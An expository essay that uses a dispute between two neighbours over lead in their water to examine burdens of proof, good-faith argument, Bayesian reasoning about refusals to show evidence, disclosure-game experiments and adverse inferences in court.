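A denial without an argument ("No, it isn't") is no more informative than a bare "why?". The bound challenge is usually the best choice for someone who only doubts, because it lets them raise a possibility without taking on a burden of proof. Van Laar and Krabbe borrow the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's idea of a cautious assertion, a claim only that the other person has not ruled something out. Ben claims only that the laboratory may have used a stagnant tap, so he does not have to prove that it did.

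A doubter can also be vague about what evidence would satisfy them. *Criticism in Need of Clarification* (van Laar, 2014) gives the example of a critic who says "Why? Says who?" without indicating whether the opinion of an expert, someone in a position to know, or the general public would be convincing. If the name of the laboratory and the date of the test would satisfy Ben, he should say so, since Ana may be willing to give him those.

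Whether Ben has to explain himself depends on what he had already accepted. If he never accepted the statement he is questioning, van Laar and Krabbe let Ana ask for his reasons but do not oblige him to give them, though the discussion is better if he does. They are stricter about presumptions, which for them include points the two agreed on at the start and those that come with the setting, as when a biologist takes part in a biological discussion. Ana may have entered the discussion relying on these. If Ben reopens one, he must explain why and, if Ana asks, argue that reopening it is legitimate. They call a failure to explain "thwarting". But he does not have to prove that the presumption is false.

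In a published reply to their paper, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal objected that this could not apply to every kind of debate. In what he calls a dispute, each side wants to defeat the other, so telling an opponent how to answer would be self-defeating. He contrasted this with Leibniz, who read other people's writings to find what would improve him, not to find their failures. Dascal's objection limits where the burden applies, but the burden still holds when both people want to know about the water. If one of them refuses to give any hint of what would help, that person may even have started to care more about winning.

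### Whether explaining makes people less certain

Ben might hope that his questions will inform him and also make Ana less sure, since she might notice gaps in what she knows while trying to explain herself. Psychologists call a version of this the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how a toilet or a combination lock works until they have to explain it.

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this also happens with political policies. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After they explained, step by step, how two of the policies would work, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The experiment also measured how extreme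 their positions were, from 0 for the middle of the scale to 3 for either end. Among the 87 participants who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. The other 111 gave their positions only afterwards, so they had no earlier answer to stay consistent with or to make a show of softening. Their average was 1.19.

In the second experiment, 47 people explained how a policy works and 65 listed reasons for their position on it. Only those who explained it became more moderate. In the third experiment, 92 people did one task or the other and could then donate a 20-cent bonus to a relevant advocacy group. Those with the strongest initial views were less likely to donate if they had explained the policy than if they had listed reasons.

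Later attempts to reproduce the shift toward more moderate positions failed. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two preregistered repetitions of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 participants, and one of the third, with 343. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate. FORRT's online record of replications, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists a second failure, by Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. These failures deserve more weight than the original result because the original effect on positions was small, and Crawford and Ruscio's two repetitions of the second experiment together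 had more than six times as many participants as the original.

Even the original findings would give Ben little reason to expect Ana to back down. When he asks "How do you know?", he is asking for the grounds of her belief, which is more like asking her to list reasons than to explain a mechanism. Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce the older finding that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. Ben should ask because he wants the answer. If he asks to make Ana doubt herself, it probably won't work, and she may well notice what he is doing.

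### Reasons for refusing

Someone who sincerely believes a claim can have many reasons for not producing the evidence. It is best to ask an open question first, such as "What stops you from showing me?", because listing possible reasons would offer the person a ready-made excuse. Ben can then ask something more specific.

Ana may have forgotten her source. People often remember a conclusion long after forgetting where they read it. Ben can ask roughly when she saw the report and what else was in it. If she has only forgotten where she read it, she can probably remember something about it and has no reason to object if he looks for it himself.

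If she has promised to keep the report private, Ben can ask whom she promised and whether that person might release her. She may not be free to name the person, but she can still pass on his request. If she wants Ben to believe her, she should welcome a way to give him something without breaking her promise.

Ana may also refuse because providing the evidence would take too much work or money. She may have to search through years of paperwork, or pay the laboratory for a copy. Ben can ask how much work it would be and whether he could do it for her. If he offers to go through the boxes himself and she still says it would be too much trouble, the work was not her only reason for refusing.

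Ana may think that she has already given the evidence, which is a common misunderstanding in groups. If she went through the figures at a tenants' meeting, she may be tired of the subject and feel that she has done her part. But if Ben was not there, she has not yet defended the claim to him. He can ask her to point him to the evidence.

Sometimes Ana may refuse because she fears that Ben will show the report to the landlord, or search it for a misprint and then dismiss the whole thing. He can ask what she thinks he would do with it. Discussing lead further will not ease her fear, but he might ease it by promising not to copy the report or by suggesting that she show it to a neighbour they both trust.

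Finally, she may think the claim is so obvious that Ben's request seems insincere. Ben can ask what she would tell someone who moved in yesterday. Obvious facts usually have evidence close at hand, such as a notice in the hallway, so she should be able to give an honest answer quickly.

These questions are worth asking even though a dishonest person could give a plausible answer to any of them, because most answers give Ben something to check or an offer to make. How much a refusal should lower his confidence in the claim depends on how likely Ana would be to refuse if the claim were true, which he can judge much better once he knows her reason.

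### Evasions, and trust in a speaker's word

All these reasons are compatible with Ben reasonably wanting evidence. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst described three ways of evading the burden of proof that imply it would be unreasonable for him to want it. A speaker can present the claim as self-evident ("everybody knows these pipes are poisonous"), guarantee it personally ("you can take it from me"), or word it so that nothing could count against it. For example, if Ana says that no properly conducted test would find the water safe, she can dismiss any test that does as improperly conducted.

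The first of these is hard to tell apart from a sincere belief that the claim is obvious, since the speaker may use the same words for both. If the listener persists, a sincere speaker can normally say what makes the claim obvious, whereas an evasive one tends to suggest that only a fool would ask. Ben can detect the third by asking what Ana would conclude if an independent laboratory tested every tap and found no lead. If she would explain away that result and any other, then no test could support her claim about the water either.

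The objection to personal guarantees is less straightforward, because much of what people know rests on someone's word. Two philosophers have argued that telling is supposed to work this way. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), distinguished a person's word from evidence such as a photograph. A photograph supports a conclusion whether or not anyone meant it to, whereas someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and offers that as a reason to believe it. Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), described telling as an invitation. On views like these, if Ben treats Ana's statement as a reading from an instrument of unknown reliability, he has declined what she offered. That helps to explain why people feel insulted when a friend asks them for proof.

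The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has pressed a well-known objection about eavesdroppers. Suppose a third neighbour hears Ana through the wall. Ana has not invited this neighbour to trust her, yet the neighbour seems to have as good a reason as Ben to think the water contains lead. If so, the invitation may explain what Ana and Ben owe each other as friends, but the support for the belief comes from Ana's reliability, which is a matter of evidence.

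The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ana may properly offer her word, and Ben may accept it. But if he declines and she acts as if her word had settled the question, she is starting to evade her burden of proof. She can vouch that she read a report, but she can't vouch in the same way that the laboratory tested the right tap, because she is relying on someone else's word for that.

### How far to presume good faith

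Ben has to decide how to treat Ana before he knows which of these things she is doing. Two writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, have disagreed about how to do this. Duncan Sabien proposed a guideline that people should aim to converge on truth and behave as if the others in the discussion were doing so too. Zack M. Davis objected that people should aim for the truth and not particularly care about converging. He compared a debate to a prediction market, in which people bet on future events and profit by being right where the rest of the market is wrong. On this view, an argument's merits and faults don't depend on its author's intentions, so people can judge the argument without considering them.

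In *On “aiming for convergence on truth”*, the forum user gjm largely sided with Sabien. He took Sabien to mean that people should try to learn and to teach, and expect to end up closer together as a result, not that they should aim for agreement itself. He also argued that you can disagree with someone without thinking badly of how they reason. If he had a proof of a theorem and heard that the mathematician Terence Tao had proved the opposite, he might think it 70 per cent likely that the mistake was his own and 25 per cent likely that it was Tao's. Even if careful checking raised the chance that Tao was wrong to 95 per cent, he would have no reason to doubt that Tao was trying to get it right.

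gjm's main argument was about incentives. Suppose two people disagree about theoretical physics in front of an audience that knows less than they do. Each can either do the calculation and report the result honestly, or give a loose argument designed to persuade. If one calculates and the other persuades, the audience follows only the loose argument and admires the wrong person. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Davis had said that honest inquiry is nothing like this, because nobody benefits from deliberately getting things wrong. gjm replied that people who want esteem can. He thought that presuming good faith makes real good faith more likely, because someone who suspects the other side of playing to the audience will soon do the same.

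Davis is right that a good argument remains good if a scoundrel makes it, and his advice works well when the evidence is available. If Ana hands over the report, Ben can check the figures without judging her character. But she won't, so Ben has to rely on her word and cannot ignore whether she is sincere. If he wrongly presumes good faith, he may waste an afternoon, whereas if he wrongly accuses her of lying, he may lose a friend and will certainly not see the report. He therefore risks little by presuming good faith, as long as he does not have to hand over money because of it.

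A person can also be rude and still argue in good faith. Davis imagined a speaker who admits that he thinks the other person's arguments are bad and that he wants to refute them in public, partly to raise his own status. Sabien and gjm agreed that this speaker would be rude but in good faith, because he is open about what he is doing.

### Whether authors owe answers to their critics

Members of LessWrong have also argued for years about how many requests a claimant has to answer. The dispute centres on Said Achmiz, a long-standing member who often asked authors to define a term or give an example. In 2020 he wrote that authors are always obliged to respond to such simple requests, and that readers should assume an author who does not respond is ignorant.

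In 2023, after a conflict between Achmiz and Sabien spread across many discussions, the moderators suspended both until they could agree on terms. The announcement, *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* (2023), described them as perhaps the two most complained-about users since the site's relaunch, but also as people with many good qualities. The moderators limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Two years later the head moderator, Oliver Habryka, banned him for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours on the problem in almost every one of the previous seven years.

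Habryka mainly argued that criticizing is much easier than answering criticism. A critic can ask a question in a moment, has no claim of his own to defend, and can leave whenever he likes. Habryka guessed that an author needs about five times as long to write an answer that readers will accept. This does no harm among people who trust each other, but a hostile critic could wear down almost any author by asking questions, however good the author's work was. Habryka also complained that Achmiz's questions could be read either as curiosity or as an accusation, and that Achmiz denied the accusation whenever somebody asked about it. In a university seminar, people can usually tell the difference, and someone who keeps asking questions that are easy to answer loses the others' patience. Habryka thought that a forum, where people come and go and only a few vote on the later comments, has no such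 check.

In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Davis (2026) pointed out that Achmiz had qualified his 2020 statement the same day, saying that the author need not reply personally as long as somebody answers the question somewhere. In 2023 Achmiz had gone further and told people to downvote and ignore any comment of his that they found useless. Davis accepted that asking a question takes less effort than answering it, but thought this irrelevant, because an honest author gains from a question that exposes a flaw and readers can vote down a foolish one. Authors could also already ban a commenter from their own posts, and eight had banned Achmiz. Davis said he had benefited from Achmiz's criticism himself when he emailed him several versions of a confusing passage. Achmiz kept saying that it was unclear until Davis gave up an analogy he was fond of, and the passage then made sense.

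They also disagreed about whether Achmiz had driven authors away. Habryka had named several. Davis checked two and found that Scott Alexander remembered no personal experience of Achmiz, while Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his bad impression had turned into a good one. Habryka answered that he was recalling earlier conversations with both men, and that he would have imposed the ban without any complaints from authors. Davis did confirm some complaints, including that Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz.

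Habryka's figure of five to one is a guess, but Davis does not dispute the imbalance. Davis lists innocent reasons for silence, such as that the author missed the question or did not think it worth the time. But he also insists that silence is some evidence that the author has no answer, and that no rule of etiquette can change this. His own argument therefore suggests that an author who ignores a reasonable question loses a little credibility with every reader who sees it, and that avoiding this loss takes time she may reasonably want for something else. Davis would say that this pressure is appropriate when the question is good. The ban is due to run until 2028, and the two sides still disagree about how well readers can tell good questions from bad ones.

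Van Laar and Krabbe's burden of criticism would remove part of this problem. If a critic asks for an example and says what kind would satisfy him, the author can answer in two sentences or see at once that she can't. It would not help an author who has a hundred clear and reasonable critics. She can only answer the best of them and say that she is not answering the rest.

### When to stop presuming good faith

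A pattern of behavior is a sign of bad faith if it continues after the other person has had a chance to correct it. A single refusal or hostile question is not enough.

The clearest sign on Ana's side is a reason that changes whenever Ben resolves it. She says that the report is confidential, and he offers to read it with the names covered. Then she says it is too much trouble to find, and he offers to collect it. Then she says she has already told him everything he needs to know. Each reason could be sincere, but a person held back by the first would have been pleased when he solved it. Ben should also notice if she keeps demanding that he prove the water safe after he has said twice that he only doubts her claim, or if she answers questions about the report with remarks about his motives.

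Ben can also show signs of bad faith. He may reject every answer without saying what was missing, and refuse to say what would satisfy him. He may accept Ana's reasons and the step from them to her conclusion, then challenge the conclusion again without retracting either, which van Laar and Krabbe count as a fallacy. gjm adds signs that either side may show, including cherry-picking evidence without admitting it and posturing for an audience. Implied accusations are harder to judge, because a listener may hear one that the speaker did not intend. Habryka suggests checking whether many people consistently take a speaker to mean something he denies meaning, especially if the misunderstanding tends to help him in arguments.

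If Ben often concludes that people are arguing dishonestly, he should doubt his own judgment. According to gjm, people who seem impossible to reason with ought to be rare, and someone who meets them everywhere has either joined the wrong group or misjudged who is at fault. If Ben is still convinced that Ana is not arguing honestly, it is usually best to walk away. He could also carry on for the benefit of the other tenants, provided he realises that this is now his purpose and no longer expects to reach agreement with her.

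## What a refusal shows about the claim

Ben can walk away without seeing the report, but he will still have to make up his mind about the water. He might want to apply Hitchens's razor, which the forum user invoked against A. In full it reads: "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." Hitchens aimed it at religious belief. Readers who answered the blog post *request for reader help* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) traced the sentence to a 2003 *Slate* article and to page 150 of his book *God Is Not Great*.

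An older Latin version, *quod gratis asseritur, gratis negatur*, means that anyone may freely deny what someone else has freely asserted. This goes too far, because a denial needs support too. "Dismiss" is vaguer, since Ben could dismiss the claim that the water is over the limit by declining to accept it, by concluding that the water is within the limit, or by no longer discussing it.

### What "dismiss" can mean

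Ben need not accept a claim he has no good reason to accept. T. H. Huxley, the biologist who coined the word "agnostic", held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), he thought it wrong to claim to know or believe something without logically satisfactory evidence. He found such evidence lacking both for and against God's existence, so he recommended suspending judgment.

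Even this modest reading has exceptions. The Humanist's *Why Hitchens’ Razor is Bad Epistemology* points out that some beliefs, such as the belief that the future will resemble the past, are reasonable without evidence because we need them before anything can count as evidence. The article adds that the razor is itself asserted without evidence, so anyone who applied it strictly could dismiss the razor too. It accepts the razor as a rough guide that is right often enough, but not as a rule people must always follow.

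Ben only needs a rough guide, so these objections should not trouble him much. A bigger problem is that Ana's claim has some evidence behind it. She is a neighbour who says she has read a laboratory report, and people who say such things are right more often than people who guess. Ben may also have other evidence, such as a letter from the water company about old pipes, and her refusal does not cancel it.

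Concluding from the lack of evidence alone that the water is within the limit would be the mistake Whately described. Antony (2010), in *Where's The Evidence?*, makes this point against Hitchens and other atheist writers. They rely on evidentialism, the view that a belief is rational only if it fits one's evidence, but that rule also applies to the belief that there is no God. Antony thinks who has the burden of proof makes no difference, since needing evidence for a belief is different from having to present that evidence.

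Antony also considers a more careful version of the atheists' argument, which he takes from the philosophers Norwood Hanson and Michael Scriven. They held that having no good reason to think something exists is itself a good reason to think it does not. Hanson's examples included goblins and the Loch Ness Monster. Antony replies that there is no strong evidence that earthworms are conscious, but it would be absurd to say everyone must therefore believe they are not. The principle can even produce a contradiction. There is also no strong evidence that the boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures lies above the earthworm, so by the same reasoning we should believe that it does not, which would make earthworms conscious.

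These examples refute the principle as a general rule, but missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim. Antony himself says he could easily prove there is no pomegranate in his hand. He would see one if it were there, whereas nobody knows what an earthworm would do differently if it were conscious.

Ben may also end the conversation. He can decide how to spend his time without taking any view about the water, but he can't claim afterwards that he won the argument. If Ana thinks he has given no evidence either, she can quote the razor back at him, and they will both leave before either has shown the other anything.

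### Arguments from ignorance

People argue from ignorance when they infer that something is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Textbooks have listed this as a fallacy since John Locke. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak but not unsound, and that other arguments of the same kind are good. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". Only the first seems foolish, although both rely on a lack of evidence.

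They explain the difference with Bayes' theorem, which underlies the rule for updating odds. Three numbers determine how much it means when a drug trial finds nothing:

- *n*, the sensitivity of the trial: the probability that it finds a toxic effect if the drug is toxic
- *l*, its selectivity: the probability that it finds none if the drug is not toxic
- *h*, the probability before the trial that the drug is toxic

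The probability that the drug is safe, given that the trial found nothing, is then:

*l*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*]

Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and a trial of it has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a selectivity of 0.9. If the trial finds no toxic effect, the probability that the drug is safe rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If it finds one, the probability that the drug is toxic rises to 87.5 per cent. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one, and Hahn and colleagues say this is common with clinical and psychological tests. If the trial lasted a single afternoon and had a sensitivity of only 0.1, it would find nothing 90 per cent of the time whether or not the drug was toxic, so finding nothing would leave the probability at 50 per cent. The argument about ghosts is similarly weak, because nobody has a test that would reliably detect a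 ghost and most people think ghosts very unlikely to begin with.

The strength of an argument from silence similarly depends on how complete the record is. Hahn and colleagues imagine someone asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming. The organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This means almost nothing if nobody has replied to the invitation yet. The more people have replied, the more strongly it suggests that Smith will be there, and if everybody has replied, it means that he is coming.

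To test whether people reason like this, the researchers asked 72 Cardiff undergraduates to rate arguments about four kinds of record: a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Each argument drew a conclusion about the facts from what the record said or did not say. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments of the ghost type, where something is so because the record does not deny it, averaged 3.36. They scored much higher in the library case, where the students gave 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing, and 4.0 to the argument that it was missing because the catalogue did not say it was there. The students always rated arguments from a direct statement in the record above arguments from either kind of silence.

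In another experiment, 73 students and staff read short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another, for example that privatising public transport is beneficial. On average, they rated arguments from a reliable source 5.58 and those from an unreliable source 3.21. Whether the argument was positive or negative mattered far less (4.53 against 4.27). The participants judged written examples in which they had no stake, and neither experiment shows that they worked out probabilities. But they did treat missing evidence as a matter of degree, as they should under the theory.

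Hahn and colleagues also criticise the usual explanation of what is wrong with the ghost argument, that the speaker has tried to shift the burden of proof. They point out that a speaker who gives a good reason has not shifted the burden, so anyone who makes this charge has already assumed that the reason is bad. They are right that the charge cannot show how weak an argument is, though it can still be a fair complaint about the speaker's conduct.

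### Putting numbers on Ana's refusal

Suppose that before Ana said anything, Ben thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the water was over the limit, which is odds of 1 to 9. He thinks Ana is careful, and that she would be six times as likely to tell him what she did if it were true as if it were false. Her assertion has a likelihood ratio of 6:

odds after she speaks = 6 × 1/9 = 2/3

That is a credence of 40 per cent. Then he asks for the report and she refuses. If her claim were true, he would expect her to hand it over, and he puts the probability of a refusal at only 0.2. If it were false, he puts it at 0.6. She might have no report, or have realised that it does not support her. He doesn't put it at 1, because she could have misread a real report and be happy to show it. The likelihood ratio of the refusal is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3:

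odds after she refuses = 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

This is a credence of about 18 per cent. Ana's refusal has reduced Ben's confidence in the claim by more than half, but he should still think it more likely than he did before she mentioned it.

If he knows that she has promised to keep the report private, the result is very different. He would then expect her to refuse in either case, perhaps with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio is 7/8, and his credence falls only from 40 to about 37 per cent. This is why it was worth asking for her reason. If he can't tell whether there was a promise, he has to average over the possibilities:

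| What Ben knows | Chance she refuses if the claim is true | Chance she refuses if it is false | His credence after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would explain a refusal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 18% |
| She promised to keep the report private | 0.7 | 0.8 | 37% |
| There is an even chance that she made such a promise, whatever the truth about the water | 0.45 | 0.70 | 30% |
| She has always shown him documents at once in earlier disputes, and has made no promise | 0.1 | 0.7 | 9% |

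Ben ends up below the 10 per cent he started from only in the last row. For the refusal to outweigh the assertion, its likelihood ratio must be below 1/6, which means Ana would have to be more than six times as likely to refuse if her claim were false as if it were true.

That is a lot to infer from a refusal, which is more direct evidence about the report than about the water. If Ben became certain that there had never been a report and Ana had no other source, he should go back to roughly 10 per cent. He would no longer have a reason to rely on what she said, but he would have no new evidence that the pipes were safe. To go well below 10 per cent, he would normally need some reason to think she had seen a result that contradicted her claim.

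Several refusals could also lower his credence, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose Ana also refuses to name the laboratory. If that refusal had its own ratio of 1/3, his credence would fall from 18 to about 7 per cent. But the same promise, or the same quarrel with Ben, might explain both refusals, and treating them as separate would then count the same evidence twice.

The figures are guesses. If Ben put the chance that a truthful Ana would refuse at 0.3 instead of 0.2, he would end up at 25 per cent instead of 18. Writing the figures down still helps, because he and Ana can then argue about the specific question of how likely a person in her position would be to refuse.

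### Why silence can suggest the worst

In some situations a refusal reveals nearly everything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the unravelling result. In a simple example, a seller has a product whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. She knows the quality and can either prove it with a free certificate or say nothing, but she can't lie. The buyer knows these rules and pays a price equal to the quality he expects on average, so the seller wants him to expect the highest quality possible.

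If no seller showed a certificate, the buyer would expect a quality of 3. A seller with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing hers. Once those sellers have done so, the buyer knows that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, so he expects only 2. Now the seller with a 3 should speak up, and so on:

| Qualities whose sellers are still silent | What the buyer expects from a silent seller | Who gains by showing a certificate |
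|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Sellers with a 4 or a 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Sellers with a 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Sellers with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

At the end, buyers take silence to mean a 1. A seller with a 2 or more has no reason to go back to silence, since she would get the price of a 1. A seller with a 1 gets the same price whether she speaks or not.

The same reasoning applies to Ana only if Ben knows that she has a report she can show, that she would lose nothing by showing it, and that she wants him to think as well of it as possible. She must also expect him to conclude from a refusal that the report is weak. Her report could be anything from a written-up rumour to a recent test of their own taps by an accredited laboratory. If all these conditions hold, Ben should expect the worst kind, because she would have shown him a better one.

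Suppose first that it costs the seller 1.25 to show her certificate. A seller with a 5 still gains by showing it, because she keeps 3.75 instead of 3. The buyer then expects 2.5 from a silent seller, so a seller with a 4 also gains slightly by showing hers. After that he expects 2. A seller with a 3 would keep only 1.75 by showing hers, so she stays silent and the unravelling stops. The buyer can no longer tell a silent 3 from a silent 1. Ana might well stay silent for a similar reason, because she would rather have Ben doubt her than anger the plumber by breaking a promise.

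The seller may also have no certificate, a possibility that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there are ten sellers. Five have certificates for qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other five have no certificate and do not know their quality, which averages 3. The five without certificates have to stay silent, so the sellers with a 1 and a 2 can hide among them. The seven silent sellers then have an average quality of 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6, so the seller with a 3 shows the certificate and the seller with a 2 does not. Silence is still a bad sign, but only a mild one. This may be close to Ana's situation, since she said she had seen a report, not that she had a copy.

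A person may also refuse as a matter of policy. Someone who shows good evidence today will find it harder to explain a refusal next year, when the evidence may be bad, so she may prefer never to show anything. If Ana never shows anyone her letters, whatever is in them, she will refuse whether her claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and Ben learns nothing about the claim from her refusal.

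The meaning of silence can even depend on what people expect it to mean. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, study a patient who sues a doctor for negligence with only limited evidence. If both sides are known to have all the evidence and can produce it cheaply, one of them will always want to reveal it. But if they may lack evidence, a party can successfully hide harmful facts, as Steven Shavell and Hyun Song Shin had shown. Demougin and Fluet find that there may then be two stable outcomes, in each of which the court's reading of silence proves correct. If the court holds silence against the doctor, a careful doctor will produce his records, so a silent one probably was negligent. Otherwise even a careful doctor has no reason to pay to produce them, and his silence means little.

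The second outcome resembles how neighbours ordinarily deal with each other. If Ana assumes that Ben will take her word, or that he will never believe her, she has no reason to go to the trouble of showing him the report. Ben could tell her that he is undecided and that the report would change his mind. If she still refused, her refusal would be stronger evidence against her claim.

### What people infer from silence

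In laboratory games like the one with the certificates, the unravelling stops early. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play 45 rounds each at Harvard Business School. In each round a computer paired the players at random and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was close to the truth. Everyone knew these rules and knew that the five numbers were equally likely.

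Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90 per cent of the time and a 3 more than 80 per cent. They reported a 2 only 44.5 per cent of the time and a 1 only 11 per cent. In theory they should always have reported a 2, but a sender with a 2 usually did better by keeping quiet, because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.3 on average when a sender skipped.

Receivers guessed too high even compared with the numbers that senders actually withheld. The gap was clearest in a version with numbers from 1 to 10, played by 84 people, where the hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and the guesses averaged 3.4. Jin and colleagues also asked receivers how often they thought senders had reported each number. In one of the groups without feedback, receivers guessed that senders had reported a 2 about 28 per cent of the time, when the true figure was about 43 per cent. They underestimated how willing senders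 were to reveal middling numbers, so they did not see how low a hidden number was likely to be, even though many of them had played as senders themselves. Raising the stakes tenfold did not help receivers either.

Feedback helped a good deal. Players who were told the number after every round guessed 1.9 on average after a silence, and in the last 15 rounds they hardly overestimated at all. A later experiment by Li and Schipper (2018), which Jin and colleagues describe, suggests that such learning is narrow, because people had trouble applying it when the number of possible values changed.

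Similar signs appear outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens. Colin Camerer and two colleagues found in 2012 that these films tend to be worse and that audiences do not fully allow for this. But a 1989 experiment in which buyers competed in auctions did find unravelling, so competition between buyers may have had some of the effect that feedback had at Harvard.

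The Harvard experiment does not show that Ben is too trusting of Ana. Every sender in it had a number, could report it for free, and profited from a high guess, so the receivers could rule out every innocent reason for silence. They were still not suspicious enough. Ben cannot rule out innocent reasons, and no one has shown that people are too trusting when a neighbour won't show them a letter. He can learn more from how well feedback worked. If he has seen Ana refuse before and later found out why, he can estimate the chances in his calculation much better than he could for a stranger.

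### Missing evidence in court

Courts have faced this problem for centuries. In *Blatch v Archer* (1774), Lord Mansfield called it a maxim that evidence should be weighed according to the proof that one side could have produced and the other could have contradicted. Sopinka and Lederman (1974), in *The Law of Evidence in Civil Cases*, explain that this led to a well-known rule. If a party could have given evidence that would have cleared up the facts but did not, the court may draw an "adverse inference" that the evidence would have been unfavourable to that party.

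An even older case, from 1722, comes close to the unravelling result. A chimney sweep's boy sued a goldsmith who had taken the stones from a jewel the boy had found. The judge told the jury to presume that the jewel was of the finest quality, and to set the damages accordingly, unless the goldsmith produced it. The court could make the assumption least favourable to the goldsmith because he certainly had the evidence and could easily have produced it.

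*Nonproduction of Witnesses as Deliberative Evidence*, a law journal article that mentions this case, gives two reasons for drawing such inferences. First, common sense leads litigants to produce the most persuasive evidence they can, so a failure to produce evidence suggests that they do not have it. Second, it is good policy to put litigants under pressure to produce evidence. This second reason has nothing to do with how likely the claim is, since a court may want to penalize silence simply so that people will speak next time. Ben can tell Ana that he will trust her less if she refuses, but he should not pretend to find the claim less likely than he does.

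Australian courts allow a weaker inference. The barrister Paul Duggan explains in *Is your enemy’s enemy your friend?* that, under the rule in *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), a court may infer that an absent witness would not have helped the side that failed to call them. This is weaker than inferring that the witness would have harmed that side. If Ben infers only that the report would not have helped Ana, he goes back to about his original 10 per cent. If he infers that it would have hurt her, he goes lower. *Inferences arising from failure to call a witness* (2009) adds that the rule cannot fill gaps in the evidence or turn suspicion into inference. The rule can work against either party, regardless of who has the burden of proof.

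The UK Supreme Court took a less technical approach in a case about a postman, Mr Efobi. He was born in Nigeria, had computing qualifications, and made more than 30 unsuccessful applications for management and IT jobs at Royal Mail between 2011 and 2015. He claimed racial discrimination. Royal Mail called as witnesses two managers who knew how recruitment worked, but nobody who had rejected him. He argued that the tribunal should have held this against the company.

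Giving the court's judgment in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi*, Leggatt (2021) thought that whether to draw an adverse inference was "just a matter of ordinary rationality" and that tribunals should not need law books to decide. They should consider whether the absent witness was available, what the witness could reasonably have been expected to say, what other evidence there was on the point, and how much the point mattered. But the person asking for an inference must first say exactly what it is. Mr Efobi's lawyers wanted the tribunal to infer that the successful applicants were of a different race from him, and that the recruiters had known his race.

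The court rejected both inferences. A company has no duty to call witnesses in case they remember something that would help the other side. The recruiters had to sift thousands of applications, and the tribunal had found no reason to believe that they had looked at Mr Efobi's place of birth. Even with both inferences, he would have shown only that people of different races had been treated differently, which by itself is not enough for a tribunal to conclude that race was the reason. Under the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could find discrimination. If the claimant does so, the employer must prove that there was none, because it knows its own reasons and the claimant does not. Leggatt accepted that the missing witnesses might have put Royal Mail in difficulty if Mr Efobi had got that far.

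Ben can follow Leggatt and state precisely what he infers from the refusal. "She's hiding something" could mean that there is no report, that the laboratory tested another building, or that the result was under the limit. Each would explain the refusal, but each implies something different about the water. Ben should also ask whether Ana has a good reason for refusing. In *COPA v Wright* (2024), a case about a man who said he had invented Bitcoin, the High Court in London repeated that a court may hold an expected witness's silence against a party unless there is a credible reason for it.

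### The silence of an accused person

Criminal courts are more cautious, because an innocent person may have good reasons not to talk to the police. In *Case of John Murray v. the United Kingdom* (1996), police had found Murray in a house where the IRA had been holding an informer captive. He refused to explain why he was there, and the trial judge held that against him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that no court may convict a person solely or mainly because of silence. But when the other evidence clearly calls for an explanation, a court may consider the lack of one when judging how persuasive the prosecution's case is. Because there was substantial evidence against Murray, the European court found it fair to hold his silence against him, but it also found that the authorities had violated his right to a lawyer.

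The limit makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. If there is little other evidence against a suspect, guilt remains unlikely even when silence is fairly strong evidence of it. Silence may count for more when the other evidence is strong but an innocent person could easily explain it. The protection also has a justification besides probability. Loucaides, dissenting in the Murray case, described the right to silence as protecting innocent people from abuse by the police. He would have ruled out adverse inferences from silence before trial, when he thought the danger of abuse existed, but would have allowed them from silence in court once the prosecution had made a case.

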